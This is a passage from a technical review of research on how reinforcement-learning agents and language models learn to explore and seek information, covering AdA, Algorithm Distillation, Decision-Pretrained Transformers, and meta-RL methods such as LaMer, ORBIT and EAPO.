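In one test task, AdA has to hold a black cube that doesn't exist yet. One of two hidden rules creates the cube from the right objects, and the other destroys objects needed to make it. The landscape blocks much of the view and has drops that the agent can't climb back up.

On its first attempts, AdA brings different objects together, which either makes the cube or triggers the destructive rule and ruins that attempt. The reset restores the objects, but AdA remembers what happened. Once it has found the right combination, it collects those objects more directly on later attempts, so it holds the cube for longer and earns more reward. With eight attempts, its score on the last one is close to that of a version with extra training on the test tasks.

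Bauer and colleagues call this "hypothesis-driven" exploration. The rising scores show that AdA remembers and uses what it finds, but an agent that tried combinations at random and remembered the successful one would also improve. The other evidence that AdA's exploration is hypothesis-driven comes from watching recordings. On their project page, Bauer and colleagues caution that their videos show common patterns and do not represent every episode.

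Demonstrations better test whether AdA's exploration depends on the information it has. An expert version of the agent controlled the first attempt while AdA received the usual observations. In one task, AdA had to bring together two objects of the same colour, but the world looked exactly like those of three other tasks with different hidden rules. AdA tried various objects when it was on its own, but after the demonstration it used the right rule immediately and got a perfect score.

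AdA had never trained on demonstrations, so this is good evidence that it explores less when it already has the solution. When the solution involved three or more rules, it tended to remember only some of them and kept exploring.

### What made adaptation better

Bauer and colleagues changed parts of the training to see which ones mattered.

| What they varied | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
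| Memory | Recurrent network, recurrent network with attention, Transformer | The plain recurrent network failed to adapt; attention recovered most of the difference |
| Choice of tasks | Random, filtered by difficulty, archive of poorly predicted tasks | Both selective methods did much better than random choice |
| Number of tasks | 200 million or 25 billion | The larger pool gave higher scores, especially for the larger network |
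| Transformer size | 6 million to 265 million weights | Larger networks did better, especially with more attempts |
| Landscapes | One empty room or thousands of layouts | In the empty room, networks above 42 million weights got worse; with many layouts, they kept improving to at least 75 million |
| Attempts in training | Up to 6 or up to 24 | With more attempts in training, the agent kept improving beyond 13 attempts |

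The two sets of landscapes had a similar number of tasks, so the comparison suggests that variety matters as well as quantity. However, the two groups of agents started by copying different teachers, which may explain part of the difference. Larger models did better with equal amounts of experience, but with equal amounts of computing, a Transformer with about 57 million weights did best.

Extra memory helped only when the agent also trained with more attempts. This fits the idea that agents learn to explore when what they find stays useful for longer. But the researchers measured scores, which also rise if an agent uses information better without exploring differently.

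### Comparison with people

Bauer and colleagues recruited 100 people, who practised on 23 tasks and then played 30 hand-designed tasks that neither they nor AdA had trained on. Both the people and AdA improved with more attempts, and on most tasks AdA improved at least as steeply as the people did.

The comparison covers how quickly AdA and the human players adapt after training. AdA had already played for the equivalent of more than a century, and the humans brought a lifetime of other experience. Some of them also reported lag in the controls, which may have lowered their scores.

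People could solve a few tasks that AdA could not. In one, two objects had to come close together, but touching or lifting either one destroyed it, so the player had to push them with a third object. Such situations were extremely rare in AdA's training, and showing AdA a person's successful demonstration didn't help.

### Exploring without giving anything up

AdA's inputs include the number of attempts it has left. An agent that sacrifices reward for information should therefore score lower on its first attempt when it has eight attempts in total than when it has only one, because it can use the information in the seven later attempts.

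Bauer and colleagues found almost identical scores. AdA also did as well on its first attempt as an agent trained with only one attempt per task. So AdA explores, but there is no sign that it gives up reward to do so.

In XLand, the best strategy may be to go straight for the goal, however many attempts the agent has. In one of the hand-designed tasks, the goal object is behind one of two large blocks, and the agent has time to reach only one of them per attempt. Whether it has one attempt or eight, it should pick a block and go there. If the object isn't there, the agent knows to try the other block next time. As in Duan and colleagues' mazes, the agent gathers information by looking for the object.

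The researchers acknowledge that their training may instead have discouraged exploration that gives up immediate reward, because it counted reward from every attempt and discounted later rewards. Either way, AdA is weaker evidence that agents give up reward for information than the small network that pulled the eleventh arm. The AdA results can't show whether the agent would give up reward for useless information, because they haven't shown that it does so for any information.

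### Many goals, one kind of world

XLand can generate more than $10^{40}$ tasks from a small set of parts. Bauer and colleagues based that estimate on four shapes, three colours and seven relations. The controls and physics stay the same, and every hidden rule makes some objects vanish, and possibly others appear, when a certain condition holds. In most of the 1,000 automatically generated test tasks, the agent therefore has the same kinds of things to discover as in training, with different details.

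AdA could do well on its tasks by learning to bring objects together and watch for changes. This skill is broader than a habit tied to one goal, and it carries over to new goals. But it is suited to worlds where bringing objects together can change them, and the results don't show that AdA would look for a different kind of hidden cause.

AdA's exploration can also be narrow within XLand. In one task, AdA sees a yellow cube, loses sight of it and then has to choose between two paths. The cube is on the right, but AdA tends to go left repeatedly and earns nothing. A general tendency to explore should have led it to try the other path after one or two failures. A single demonstration corrected the error, which shows that AdA was capable of taking the right-hand path. The researchers think it may have acquired a preference for black cubes or for going left.

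Hoppmann and Scholz note that tasks in a meta-RL training set generally share the same space of possible observations, though the theory doesn't require this.

### Transfer to other worlds

*Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes MetaBFM, an agent that transferred unevenly across simulated robot-arm tasks. It learned to handle hidden variations of a single skill almost perfectly. After training on 45 different tasks, it failed on five new ones, but it could still pursue a simple new goal, reaching a given target, in all 50 environments.

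Training and test environments can differ more when they are text-based. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) describes training a language model on games such as Minesweeper and testing it on others such as Mastermind.

DeepMind's later work in 3D worlds has moved away from learning by reward alone. *SIMA 2* (2025) describes an agent built on the language model Gemini. The agent learned mainly from recordings of people playing video games, then from reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program could check. It can carry out instructions in games it never trained on, including the Viking survival game ASKA, and in realistic-looking worlds generated by another AI system. These settings differ from its training games much more than XLand's worlds differ from one another, although ASKA and the training games share activities such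 as gathering, crafting and building.

SIMA 2 can also seek information. When a user asked what some egg-shaped objects in the game No Man's Sky were made of, it walked over to them, read the on-screen text and reported that they were plants containing carbon. But the user had asked for that information. The agent's ability to look for it could also come from Gemini or the recordings of human players, so the example is weak evidence of what reward training adds.

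Google DeepMind (2025) reports that SIMA 2 can learn new games without further human recordings. Gemini sets the tasks and estimates the reward, and the agent's experience helps train its next version. SIMA 2 therefore improves through additional training, whereas AdA adapts within minutes with its weights fixed. The Decoder reports that SIMA 2 still struggles with tasks that take many steps and has limited memory, both of which would make long investigations harder.

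## Transformers that copy exploration and transformers rewarded for results

SIMA 2 may have copied its information-seeking from recordings of people, whereas AdA and the recurrent agents learned to explore mainly from reward. Researchers can compare these two ways of learning more easily in small transformers, because they can choose exactly what the network copies. Like AdA, these transformers adapt only through their context, the record of what they have done and seen so far.

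### Copying another agent's progress

Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, trained a transformer to imitate an agent that is still learning. They first ran an ordinary RL algorithm on many separate tasks and saved each learning history, from the first clumsy attempts to the point where the algorithm had mastered the task. They then trained the transformer to predict every action in these histories from what came before, by minimising:

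$$L(\theta)=-\sum_{t}\log P_{\theta}(a_t\mid h_t)$$

Here $a_t$ is the action the algorithm took, $h_t$ is its history up to that moment, and $P_\theta$ is the probability the transformer assigns to the action. The history includes past rewards, but the transformer receives no reward during training.

The algorithm improves as it learns, so its next action is often slightly better than its recent ones. A transformer that learns this pattern can continue it on a new task, using its own attempts as the history.

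In one test, Dark Room, the agent moves around a 9 × 9 grid and observes its own position but not the goal. The transformer learned to search for the goal and then return to it, and its final scores matched those of RL². It needed a context of two to four episodes to become nearly optimal. A transformer that copied only expert histories mostly failed on tasks like this, because experts go straight to the goal and never demonstrate a search.

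Laskin and colleagues also tried a ten-armed bandit, with UCB as the algorithm for the transformer to copy. The reward was usually under an odd-numbered arm in training and an even-numbered one in the test. RL² did well on the familiar bandits but handled the switch less well, while the transformer did nearly as well as UCB. UCB ignores the numbers on the arms, whereas training rewarded RL² for favouring odd ones. Exploration that carries over to new tasks therefore doesn't prove that the agent learned it from reward.

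The transformer can also learn faster than the algorithm it copies. When Laskin and colleagues kept only every tenth episode of each learning history, the transformer learned to improve more per episode than the algorithm had. But it would probably also copy the algorithm's flaws, such as the way UCB keeps trying untested arms after it has found the good one.

### Predicting the best action

*Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Xie and colleagues, 2023) trains a transformer without a learning agent to copy. The Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT) receives some past interactions with a task, which can be random, and learns to predict the best action, which the designers can supply because they built the task. On a new task, the DPT starts with an empty history, samples an action from its predicted probabilities, adds the result to its history and repeats.

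In the earlier example, a reliable machine always gives 5 points, while an uncertain one gives 10 in a quarter of the tasks and nothing in the rest. Before any pulls, a well-trained DPT gives the uncertain machine a probability of 25%, because it is the right answer in a quarter of the training tasks. Once the DPT tries that machine, the result shows which one is better, and the prediction moves to 0% or 100%.

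This is Thompson sampling. In general, the probability that action $a$ is the best one, given the history $D$, is:

$$P(a^{*}=a\mid D)=\sum_{M}P(M\mid D)\,\mathbf{1}[a\text{ is best in }M]$$

Thompson sampling draws a possible task $M$ with probability $P(M\mid D)$ and takes the action that is best in it. Drawing an action directly from $P(a^{*}=a\mid D)$ gives each action the same probability as Thompson sampling does. Rentschler and Roberts suspected that their bandit agent did something similar by accident. Lee and colleagues prove that the DPT is equivalent to Thompson sampling, assuming that the network fits its training data perfectly. For tasks with several steps, the proof also requires a small change to the training.

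Over ten pulls, Thompson sampling earns about 55.4 points on average, more than the 50 from always using the reliable machine but less than the 58.75 from testing the uncertain machine first. It falls short of the best plan because it may delay the test or make it too late. If it reaches the last pull without having tried the uncertain machine, it still picks that machine a quarter of the time, although the result can no longer help, and each such pull loses 2.5 points on average.

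In experiments with five arms and 500 pulls, the DPT matched UCB and Thompson sampling. In a version of Dark Room with goals it had never trained on, it found the goal faster than Algorithm Distillation and ended with a higher return than RL².

In one set of bandits, the payouts of different arms were related, so pulling one arm gave information about others. The DPT was trained on histories from a version of Thompson sampling that ignored this relationship, but it learned to use the relationship and clearly outperformed Thompson sampling. It did nearly as well as an algorithm that was given the relationship in advance.

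A network can behave like Thompson sampling without keeping a list of possible tasks. In *From Memories to Maps*, Fang and Rajan (2025) examined the internals of a DPT trained on small mazes and found that its method fitted neither of the two standard families of RL algorithm. It stored partial calculations in its memory of past steps and retrieved them when it had to act. The researchers supplied the exploration data, so the study shows how a DPT uses information but not how it chooses what to explore.

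### How a good prediction can end exploration

If the DPT always took its most likely action, it would start with the reliable machine, receive 5 points and learn nothing about the uncertain machine. Its prediction would stay at 75% to 25%, so it would never try the uncertain machine. The prediction would be correct at every step, but the agent would lose half of the possible reward in a quarter of the tasks.

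Wang, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Training and Generalization of Pretrained Transformer for Sequential Decision Making*, proved that something similar can happen when the action is a number, such as a price. They train their networks to minimise squared error, so the best prediction is the average of the possible right answers.

Suppose, for example, that a shop faces one of two equally likely kinds of demand. At price $p$ it sells either $40-10p$ or $16-2p$ items a day. The best price is 2 in the first case and 4 in the second, so the prediction with the smallest squared error is 3. But at a price of 3 the shop sells 10 items in both cases, so it never learns which kind of demand it faces. It keeps charging 3 and takes 30 a day, when the best price would bring in 40 or 32. A shop that picked 2 or 4 at random would know which kind of demand it faced after one day.

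Wang and colleagues show that in some pricing and bandit problems, the ideal predictor keeps losing reward at a steady rate, whichever possible environment it is in. The proof doesn't cover choices among separate arms, where sampling from the predicted probabilities keeps the agent exploring.

They didn't see the failure in their own experiments. They suggest that a trained transformer never predicts perfectly, and that its small errors vary its actions enough to reveal the missing information. Their transformers beat the standard algorithms over 100 steps, partly because they explored less. Duan and colleagues suspected the same of RL² in short trials.

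### What the student can learn from its teacher

*Transformers as Decision Makers* (Lin, Bai and Mei, 2024) gives a single theory that covers Algorithm Distillation and the DPT. In both, a teacher labels each step of a history with an action, and may have information that the student lacks. Given enough data and a suitable network, the student learns the teacher's behaviour averaged over the situations that the student can't tell apart.

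In Algorithm Distillation, the transformer imitates a teacher that chooses actions using only the history the transformer also receives, so it learns to explore as the teacher does. If the teacher explores badly, training on more histories won't help. The DPT instead learns from a teacher whose actions are based on the true task, which the transformer isn't given. The transformer has to average over every task that fits its history, and this averaging produces Thompson sampling even when the histories come from a poor agent.

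The guarantee gets weaker when the student's own histories differ from those in its training data. Suppose the arms in the training histories were picked at random from five, and the student settles on one arm. Lin and colleagues' measure of mismatch then grows fivefold with each step and reaches nearly 10 million after ten. This is a worst case, and DPTs have done well despite such mismatches. Wang and colleagues reduce the problem by letting the partly trained transformer generate two thirds of the histories in the later part of training.

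### Copying experiments

A student can learn to run experiments from a teacher that starts out knowing no more than the student does. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, tested this on systems of five variables, A to E, much like those of Dasgupta and colleagues. An expert first changed each variable in turn to see what it affected. It was then asked to make one variable as large as possible, and chose the best intervention. The agent trained only by predicting the expert's actions.

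D never affected E in the training data, even indirectly, but it was the strongest influence on E in the test. The agent still earned close to the optimal reward, so it must have discovered the link through its own experiments and used it. A simple trick could have explained much of the success of Dasgupta and colleagues' agents, so Lampinen and colleagues compared their own agent's choices with several such tricks, including repeating whichever intervention had already given the best result. The optimal strategy matched the agent's choices clearly better than any of the tricks did.

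Choosing the experiments required little thought, since the expert always tested the variables in order. A second version had ten variables, of which only five mattered in each episode, and a cue showed which five. The agent learned to test each relevant variable once and leave the others alone, even for combinations of variables it had never seen. Because of the cue, it did not have to work out for itself which variables were worth testing.

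Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a language model trained only to predict text. It had to find out whether colour, shape or texture decided which object earned a reward. The prompt contained four worked examples, which covered only two of these features. Chinchilla could tell when the third one decided the reward if the examples included explanations and reasoning, but not without them.

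Lampinen and colleagues conclude that text about experiments and their results can teach a model to experiment. They used small systems, and they expect training through interaction to produce more robust strategies.

In *Transformers in the Dark*, Kim, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested how well models could find rewards hidden in a branching tree, with noisy hints along the way. The language model Qwen3-8B did no better than picking unexplored branches at random, and its reasoning version did worse. Further training Qwen3-8B to copy records of good searches improved its results.

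### A task with a known best policy

*What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?* (Wu, Wang and Yao, 2026) compares training by copying with training by reward on the same task. The agent has to name a hidden target, and it can answer at once or call tools that give noisy evidence. Each tool has a cost, and the agent has a limited budget and number of calls. A right answer earns $\delta^{C}$, where $C$ is the total cost of the calls and $\delta$ is a number slightly below 1. A wrong answer earns nothing. The agent knows how reliable every tool is, and all these numbers change between episodes, so no fixed sequence of calls works well everywhere.

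The value of a tool call depends on how many calls remain. Suppose there are two possible targets, the agent is 70% sure of one, and the tool identifies the right target 65% of the time. Each call multiplies the final reward by 0.98.

- With one call left, the agent should answer now and earn 0.70 on average. Even if the tool named the other target, the favourite would remain more likely. The call can't change the answer, and making it would lower the average to 0.69.
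- With two calls left, the agent should call the tool. If the reading supports the favourite, it answers, and if not, it calls again. Two readings against the favourite would change its answer, and this plan earns about 0.72.

The best policy makes this calculation at every step. Leaving out the budget, the value of calling tool $e$ with $\ell$ calls left is:

$$Q_{\ell}(b,e)=\delta^{c_e}\sum_{y}p(y\mid b,e)\,V_{\ell-1}(b_y)$$

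Here $b$ is the agent's current belief, $c_e$ is the cost of the tool, $y$ is a possible reading, and $b_y$ is the belief after that reading. $V_{\ell-1}$ is the value of the best action from then on, whether that is another call or an answer. A short-sighted rule called the knowledge gradient replaces $V_{\ell-1}$ with the chance of being right if the agent answers straight after the call. In the example, this rule would answer immediately in both cases. Over 256 random tasks, the best policy averaged 0.770, the short-sighted rule 0.716, and the best sequence of calls fixed in advance 0.683.

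Wu and colleagues trained the same kind of transformer in four ways. One version learned by copying the best policy, a method they call distillation. Another received an outcome reward, which scores only the final result. The other two received process rewards, which also score intermediate steps. The one-step process reward scored each call by how much it immediately increased confidence, allowing for its cost, and gave no credit for anything that happened later. The outcome-preserving process reward combined the outcome reward with step scores that add up to the same total whatever the agent does, so the step scores can't change which policy is best.

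The table covers 1,024 situations in which the best policy and the short-sighted rule choose different actions.

| Training | Chose as the best policy does | Chose as the short-sighted rule does | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the best policy | 93.4% | 4.3% | 2.3% |
| Outcome reward | 88.7% | 8.1% | 3.2% |
| Outcome-preserving process reward | 87.9% | 8.8% | 3.3% |
| One-step process reward | 11.4% | 86.5% | 2.1% |

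The outcome-rewarded model learned a nearly optimal way to gather information without seeing any examples. On tasks that allowed six calls, more than in its training, it averaged 2.73 calls, slightly fewer than the best policy's 2.88. A model that sought information for its own sake would probably have made more calls than the best policy, though the difficulty of longer tasks could hide a weak tendency to do this.

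The one-step process reward is a kind of exploration bonus, since it rewards the model for becoming more certain. Here it made the model worse at exploring, because the model never learned to value a call that is useful only in combination with a later one.

In another set of models, Wu and colleagues kept a similar step score but varied how much credit each call received for later scores. The models agreed with the best policy in 6.9% of these situations with no such credit, 49.0% with a discount factor of 0.7, and 87.8% with a discount factor of 0.95. Models trained on step scores could therefore explore well when training also credited each call for what it made possible later.

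### Similar beliefs, different decisions

A model might choose badly because its estimate of the target probabilities is wrong. To test this, Wu and colleagues trained a simple decoder to recover the correct probabilities from each model's internal activity. The typical error was 0.021 for the outcome-rewarded model and 0.024 for the one-step model, on a scale where 1 means the decoder has learned nothing. The two models held almost the same information about the target but used it differently. Different estimates are therefore unlikely to explain their different choices, although the decoder can't show how either model used the information.

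In a more direct test, the researchers increased the number of remaining calls from two to four, kept the evidence and currently available actions the same, and measured how much probability moved between actions.

| Change | Best policy | Outcome reward | One-step process reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remaining calls, 2 to 4 | 0.204 | 0.187 | 0.021 |
| Remaining budget, 2 to 4 | 0.173 | 0.161 | 0.018 |

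Future chances influenced the outcome-rewarded model almost as much as they influenced the best policy, but had almost no influence on the one-step model. Wu and colleagues did not report this test for the model that copied the best policy.

The contrast was weaker but still present when the researchers trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on written descriptions of the tools. Even when the descriptions used unfamiliar wording, outcome reward brought the model closer to the best policy, and one-step process reward closer to the short-sighted rule. All versions did badly when the researchers swapped the descriptions between tools, so the models were relying on the text. The prompt still gave every probability, which a real search engine or laboratory instrument would not provide.

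### How to tell copied exploration from rewarded exploration

How well an agent explores on familiar tasks doesn't show how it learned to explore. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, the transformer trained to copy a teacher came even closer to the best policy than the one rewarded for results. It could do so because its teacher had to plan without knowing the target. A DPT trained on the answers of a teacher that knew the target would never call a tool. Poddar and colleagues' method has the same limitation.

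Offering an agent an action that brings only information can reveal this kind of copying. An ideal DPT, like any Thompson sampler, would never pull the informative eleventh arm, which RL² learned to pull first when trained on reward. But an agent that copied Lampinen and colleagues' expert would also take such actions, because the expert did.

Changing the number of remaining actions is a better test, because it can be run on any agent that knows that number. Given the same history, an agent that uses Thompson sampling on a bandit should behave the same with one pull left as with a hundred, whereas an agent that has learned well from outcomes should explore less as the end approaches. An agent that doesn't explore less has either copied a rule that ignores the future or been trained only on immediate rewards. An agent that does may still have copied a teacher that plans ahead. Ruling that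 out requires knowing enough about the teacher to find a situation where its method no longer gives the best action.

Copying also makes it harder to tell whether an agent has a drive to seek information. A DPT that tries the uncertain machine on its last pull does so simply because it predicts a 25% chance that this machine is the better one. Normally, giving up reward for information the agent can no longer use would be the strongest sign of such a drive.

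## Language models trained to explore on some tasks and tested on others

In 2024, most language models could not explore reliably even in a simple bandit. Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 with dozens of prompts. Only GPT-4 succeeded, with a prompt that hinted at the need to explore, included a running average of each arm's rewards and let the model reason before choosing.

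Newer models do better on harder tests, such as the DiscoverPhysics worlds, where Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benefited from choosing their own experiments. Training can still help a lot. In *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on five games with a method called ORBIT matched GPT-5.2 on two other games.

Text games like these can test transfer more strictly than XLand did, because they can differ in their rules, their actions and the kind of fact they hide.

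### Training on nine kinds of puzzle and testing on a tenth

Tajwar, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training a Generally Curious Agent*, built ten groups of text tasks in which a model must gather information in a limited number of turns. In twenty questions, guess my city, murder mystery and customer service, it questions another language model. In Wordle and Mastermind, it guesses a hidden word or code and gets feedback on each guess, and in Battleship and Minesweeper, it searches a grid. In the last two groups, it has to work out the rule behind a changing string of ones and zeros, and find the best arm of a bandit.

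The PAPRIKA method trains Llama 3.1 8B on its own attempts at tasks. The model tried each training task 20 times, or 100 times for Mastermind, making more random choices than usual. It then learned to imitate 17,181 successful attempts. Next, it trained on 5,260 pairs of attempts, each containing the attempt that solved a task in the fewest turns and a randomly chosen worse one. This training made the better attempt more likely relative to the worse one.

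This procedure rewards informative questions only indirectly. They shorten the game, so choosing the quickest successes favours them and counts against questions the model didn't need. Tajwar and colleagues similarly define curiosity as gathering only the information a task requires, which is close to the opposite of a drive to seek information for its own sake.

To test transfer, models were trained on nine groups of tasks and tested on the tenth. On the bandit task, where the model has 20 pulls and must then name the best arm, success rose from 42.25% to 62.25%. Success also rose on the other withheld groups highlighted in the paper, but the gain on Mastermind was minimal.

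The bandit result is less impressive than it looks because the rewards from the 20 pulls don't count towards the score, so the model never has to give up reward for information. Tajwar and colleagues also tried the bandit from Krishnamurthy and colleagues, where every pull counts, and PAPRIKA improved on the original model only when there were few arms. Some of the gain may come from learning the answer format instead of from better exploration, because an answer in the wrong format counts as a failure and several of the training games use the same format as the bandit.

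Training the same model on 100,000 ordinary conversations made it worse at these tasks, so extra practice at long conversations doesn't explain the gains. PAPRIKA also reduced the number of turns the model needed, which suggests that it asked better questions. In one game of twenty questions, the trained model identified an orca with its ninth question, while the original model failed in all four attempts. Yet the trained model asked whether the animal was a shark after learning that it was a mammal. That question couldn't yield new information, but a lapse in reasoning explains it at least as well as a tendency to ask questions for their own sake.

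### Three attempts with notes in between

PAPRIKA gives the model one attempt at each task. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes LaMer, a method closer to RL². The model, Qwen3-4B, gets up to three attempts at a task, always from the same starting position, and stops once it succeeds. After a failure, it writes a short reflection on what went wrong and what to try next. On the next attempt, it can read both the reflection and the record of what it did. Only success earns reward, and the reward from the next attempt also trains the model to write better reflections.

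The tests included MineSweeper, Sokoban (pushing boxes onto targets), and WebShop (finding a product that fits a description in a simulated online shop). The table compares LaMer with GiGPO, the strongest of the ordinary RL methods, which trained on the same number of attempts but treated each one separately.

| Task | Training | Solved in 1 attempt | Within 2 | Within 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | Ordinary RL | 41.6% | 43.6% | 44.1% |
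| Sokoban | LaMer | 42.4% | 52.0% | 55.9% |
| MineSweeper | Ordinary RL | 52.0% | 54.9% | 55.1% |
| MineSweeper | LaMer | 44.1% | 66.4% | 74.4% |
| WebShop | Ordinary RL | 73.4% | 74.6% | 75.2% |
| WebShop | LaMer | 67.8% | 84.4% | 89.1% |

In MineSweeper and WebShop, LaMer does worse on the first attempt and much better by the third. An agent that gave up early success for information would produce this pattern, which DeepMind's AdA never showed. But LaMer may have had less practice at first attempts, because many of its training attempts were second or third ones. The early deficit also disappeared when Jiang and colleagues repeated the MineSweeper test with Llama 3.1 8B, where LaMer led on the first attempt by 47.7% to 39.1%.

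The ordinary agent in the table had no memory of its earlier attempts. When it received the same kind of notes, it solved 60.4% of MineSweeper boards within three attempts, which cuts LaMer's lead from 19 points to 14. So LaMer's training did teach the model something, but the model may have learned how to use experience rather than how to seek it. A failed attempt at MineSweeper shows where one mine is, whether or not the player was trying to find out. In Sokoban, the player sees the whole board and knows the rules, so the gain there must come from better planning.

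LaMer's performance depended on the form of its notes. With only the reflections, it solved 80.5% of MineSweeper boards, compared with 69.5% with only the raw record and 74.4% with both. In Sokoban, its success rate with only the raw record was 34.8%, lower than with ordinary training. Language models playing Alchemy had a similar difficulty, and improved when they summarised what they had seen.

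### How much a later success should count

LaMer credits each action with the reward from its own attempt plus a share of the reward from later ones:

$$G_t^{(n)}=g_t^{(n)}+\sum_{m=n+1}^{N-1}\gamma_{\text{traj}}^{\,m-n}\,g_0^{(m)}$$

Here $g_t^{(n)}$ is the discounted reward from step $t$ to the end of attempt $n$, $g_0^{(m)}$ is the discounted reward from the whole of a later attempt $m$, and $N$ is the maximum number of attempts. The cross-episode discount factor, $\gamma_{\text{traj}}$, sets how much of a later attempt's reward counts toward an earlier one. At 0, each attempt gets credit only for its own reward, as in ordinary training. At 0.6, the usual setting, the first attempt gets 60% of the credit for a success on the second and 36% for a success on the third.

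Suppose an agent has two attempts at a task, and the trial ends at the first success. Playing to win succeeds 50% of the time on each attempt. Probing on the first attempt succeeds only 30% of the time, but raises the chance of success on the second to 80%. Playing to win then has an expected value of $0.5+0.25\gamma_{\text{traj}}$, and probing has an expected value of $0.3+0.56\gamma_{\text{traj}}$, so probing is better only when the discount factor $\gamma_{\text{traj}}$ is above about 0.65.

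Jiang and colleagues got the best results in Sokoban and WebShop with a factor of about 0.6, and only MineSweeper benefited from 0.9. This is surprising because, with a factor of 1 and no discounting within attempts, training would maximise the chance of success within three attempts, which is exactly what the score measures.

This is probably because a high factor makes learning harder. When a third attempt succeeds, training also reinforces what the model did in the first two, including moves that gave it no useful information. A high factor also weakens the incentive to solve the task promptly. In MineSweeper, where the first attempt can reveal a lot, the extra credit seems to outweigh these drawbacks.

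### How different the test tasks are

Jiang and colleagues tested transfer in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. They trained on four kinds of chore and withheld two: cooling an object and putting away two objects.

| Chore | In training? | Prompting only | Ordinary RL | LaMer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean an object | Yes | 48.4% | 67.9% | 90.2% |
| Heat an object | Yes | 44.8% | 86.6% | 89.5% |
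| Cool an object | No | 42.8% | 58.1% | 81.0% |
| Put away two objects | No | 21.2% | 36.0% | 50.2% |

The withheld chores closely resemble the practised ones. Cooling an object is much like heating it with a different appliance, and putting away two objects means doing a familiar chore twice. LaMer's 23-point lead on cooling is also about the same as its lead on cleaning, which both models had practised. The result could therefore reflect greater skill at chores rather than a transferable way of exploring. Jiang and colleagues claim transfer only to harder versions of the same task and to relatively similar domains. On the hardest boards they tried, LaMer led by 10 points in Sokoban and 5 in MineSweeper.

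ORBIT's test games differ more from its training games. The model was trained on rock-paper-scissors, Minesweeper, Hangman, Wordle and Blackjack, with three attempts at each task and a reward equal to the number of successes. It was then tested on Mastermind and on a maze in which it sees only the squares next to it. A comparison model was trained on the same five games but rewarded for single attempts. The table shows how often the 8-billion-parameter versions succeeded on their third attempt.

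| Test game | Original model | Single-attempt training | ORBIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 22% | 45% | 55% |
| Mastermind | 27% | 21% | 59% |

Training across attempts made a large difference in Mastermind, which resembles Wordle because both give feedback on guesses at a hidden sequence. In the less familiar maze, most of the gain came from single-attempt training. But similarity between tasks doesn't guarantee transfer. PAPRIKA's training also included Wordle, yet it hardly helped with Mastermind.

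Another way to vary the goal is to keep one hidden fact the same across several tasks. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Connect the Dots*, gave Qwen3-8B a series of grid puzzles with four buttons that move the player up, down, left or right. What each button does changes from one series to the next. The model writes itself a hint after each puzzle, and training credits it with success on later puzzles too. Training raised its success on isolated puzzles from 18% to 45%, and on the fourth puzzle of a series from 28% to 76%. The model learned to pass on what it had found, but it didn't have to seek this information separately, because pressing the buttons is also the only way to reach the goal. Chen and colleagues also report signs of transfer to other domains.

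Ordinary training on a single environment often makes a model worse in others. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on WebShop and saw its success rate in ALFWorld fall from 25.8% to 10.8%. Training on Sokoban lowered it to 20.5%. When they added irrelevant details to the WebShop training text, the ALFWorld score fell only to 17.8%, perhaps because the model had to learn to pick out what mattered. They measured success, not exploration, so the model may have kept its ability to investigate but forgotten how to do household tasks. Still, if rewarding results on one task had taught the model a general habit of finding things out, that habit should have helped at least somewhat in an unfamiliar house.

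### Whether varied behaviour is information-seeking

Jiang and colleagues' main measure of exploration is trajectory diversity. They let a model attempt the same task many times, group identical attempts and calculate the entropy of the result:

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of attempts that followed sequence $i$. The entropy is 0 if every attempt is the same, and highest if they all differ. LaMer's attempts were more diverse than those of models with ordinary training, but less diverse than the original model's.

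The original model solved only 4.5% of MineSweeper boards on its first attempt, so it evidently didn't learn much from the variety in its actions. Clicking at random would also score highly on diversity. Conversely, Wang and colleagues' network began every trial of the eleven-armed bandit with the same informative pull, which adds nothing to diversity. The measure can show that training has not narrowed a model to one fixed routine, but not that the model chooses actions for the information they provide.

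ORBIT instead counts how many new squares of the maze a model visited after a failed first attempt. The average was 1.64 for the original model, 4.11 after single-attempt training and 4.69 with ORBIT. Most of the increase came from single-attempt training, which gave no credit for later attempts. New squares give a model information about the maze, but the model also has to cross them to reach the goal.

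A more informative test would be to replace a model's first attempt with a random one and see whether its later attempts get worse, much as Denil and colleagues replaced their agents' pokes.

### Training that rewards exploration directly

Hua, Yue and Ren (2026), in *Learning to Explore*, found that telling trained agents to explore often doesn't help them. They tested agents trained with four methods, including LaMer, on phone-app tasks from AndroidWorld, and told them to try alternative actions in unfamiliar situations until they had enough information. Success rates fell in eight of twelve comparisons, including those for all three sizes of the LaMer agent. The smallest LaMer agent dropped from 61.2% to 56.3%. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) likewise reports that models trained only on tasks gained little from a separate exploration phase, or did worse with one. The instruction to explore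 may have disrupted strategies that worked, but these agents had evidently not learned a general exploration skill that they could use when asked.

Hua and colleagues' method, exploration-aware policy optimisation (EAPO), has the agent keep notes on what to try and what it has learned. A second network estimates how much these notes help the agent succeed. The agent's exploration reward is the larger of the estimated value of its current notes and the discounted value of those notes with the latest observation added. The discount applies twice because the agent needs one step to see something new and another to use it. With a discount factor of 0.9, an observation has to raise the estimated value by nearly a quarter before it increases the reward.

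EAPO's exploration bonus, like DREAM's, is aimed at useful information. The largest EAPO agent succeeded on 82.1% of AndroidWorld tasks, compared with 61.0% for LaMer. EAPO agents had also learned from examples how to undo an action, but removing only the exploration reward still lowered success substantially in every environment.

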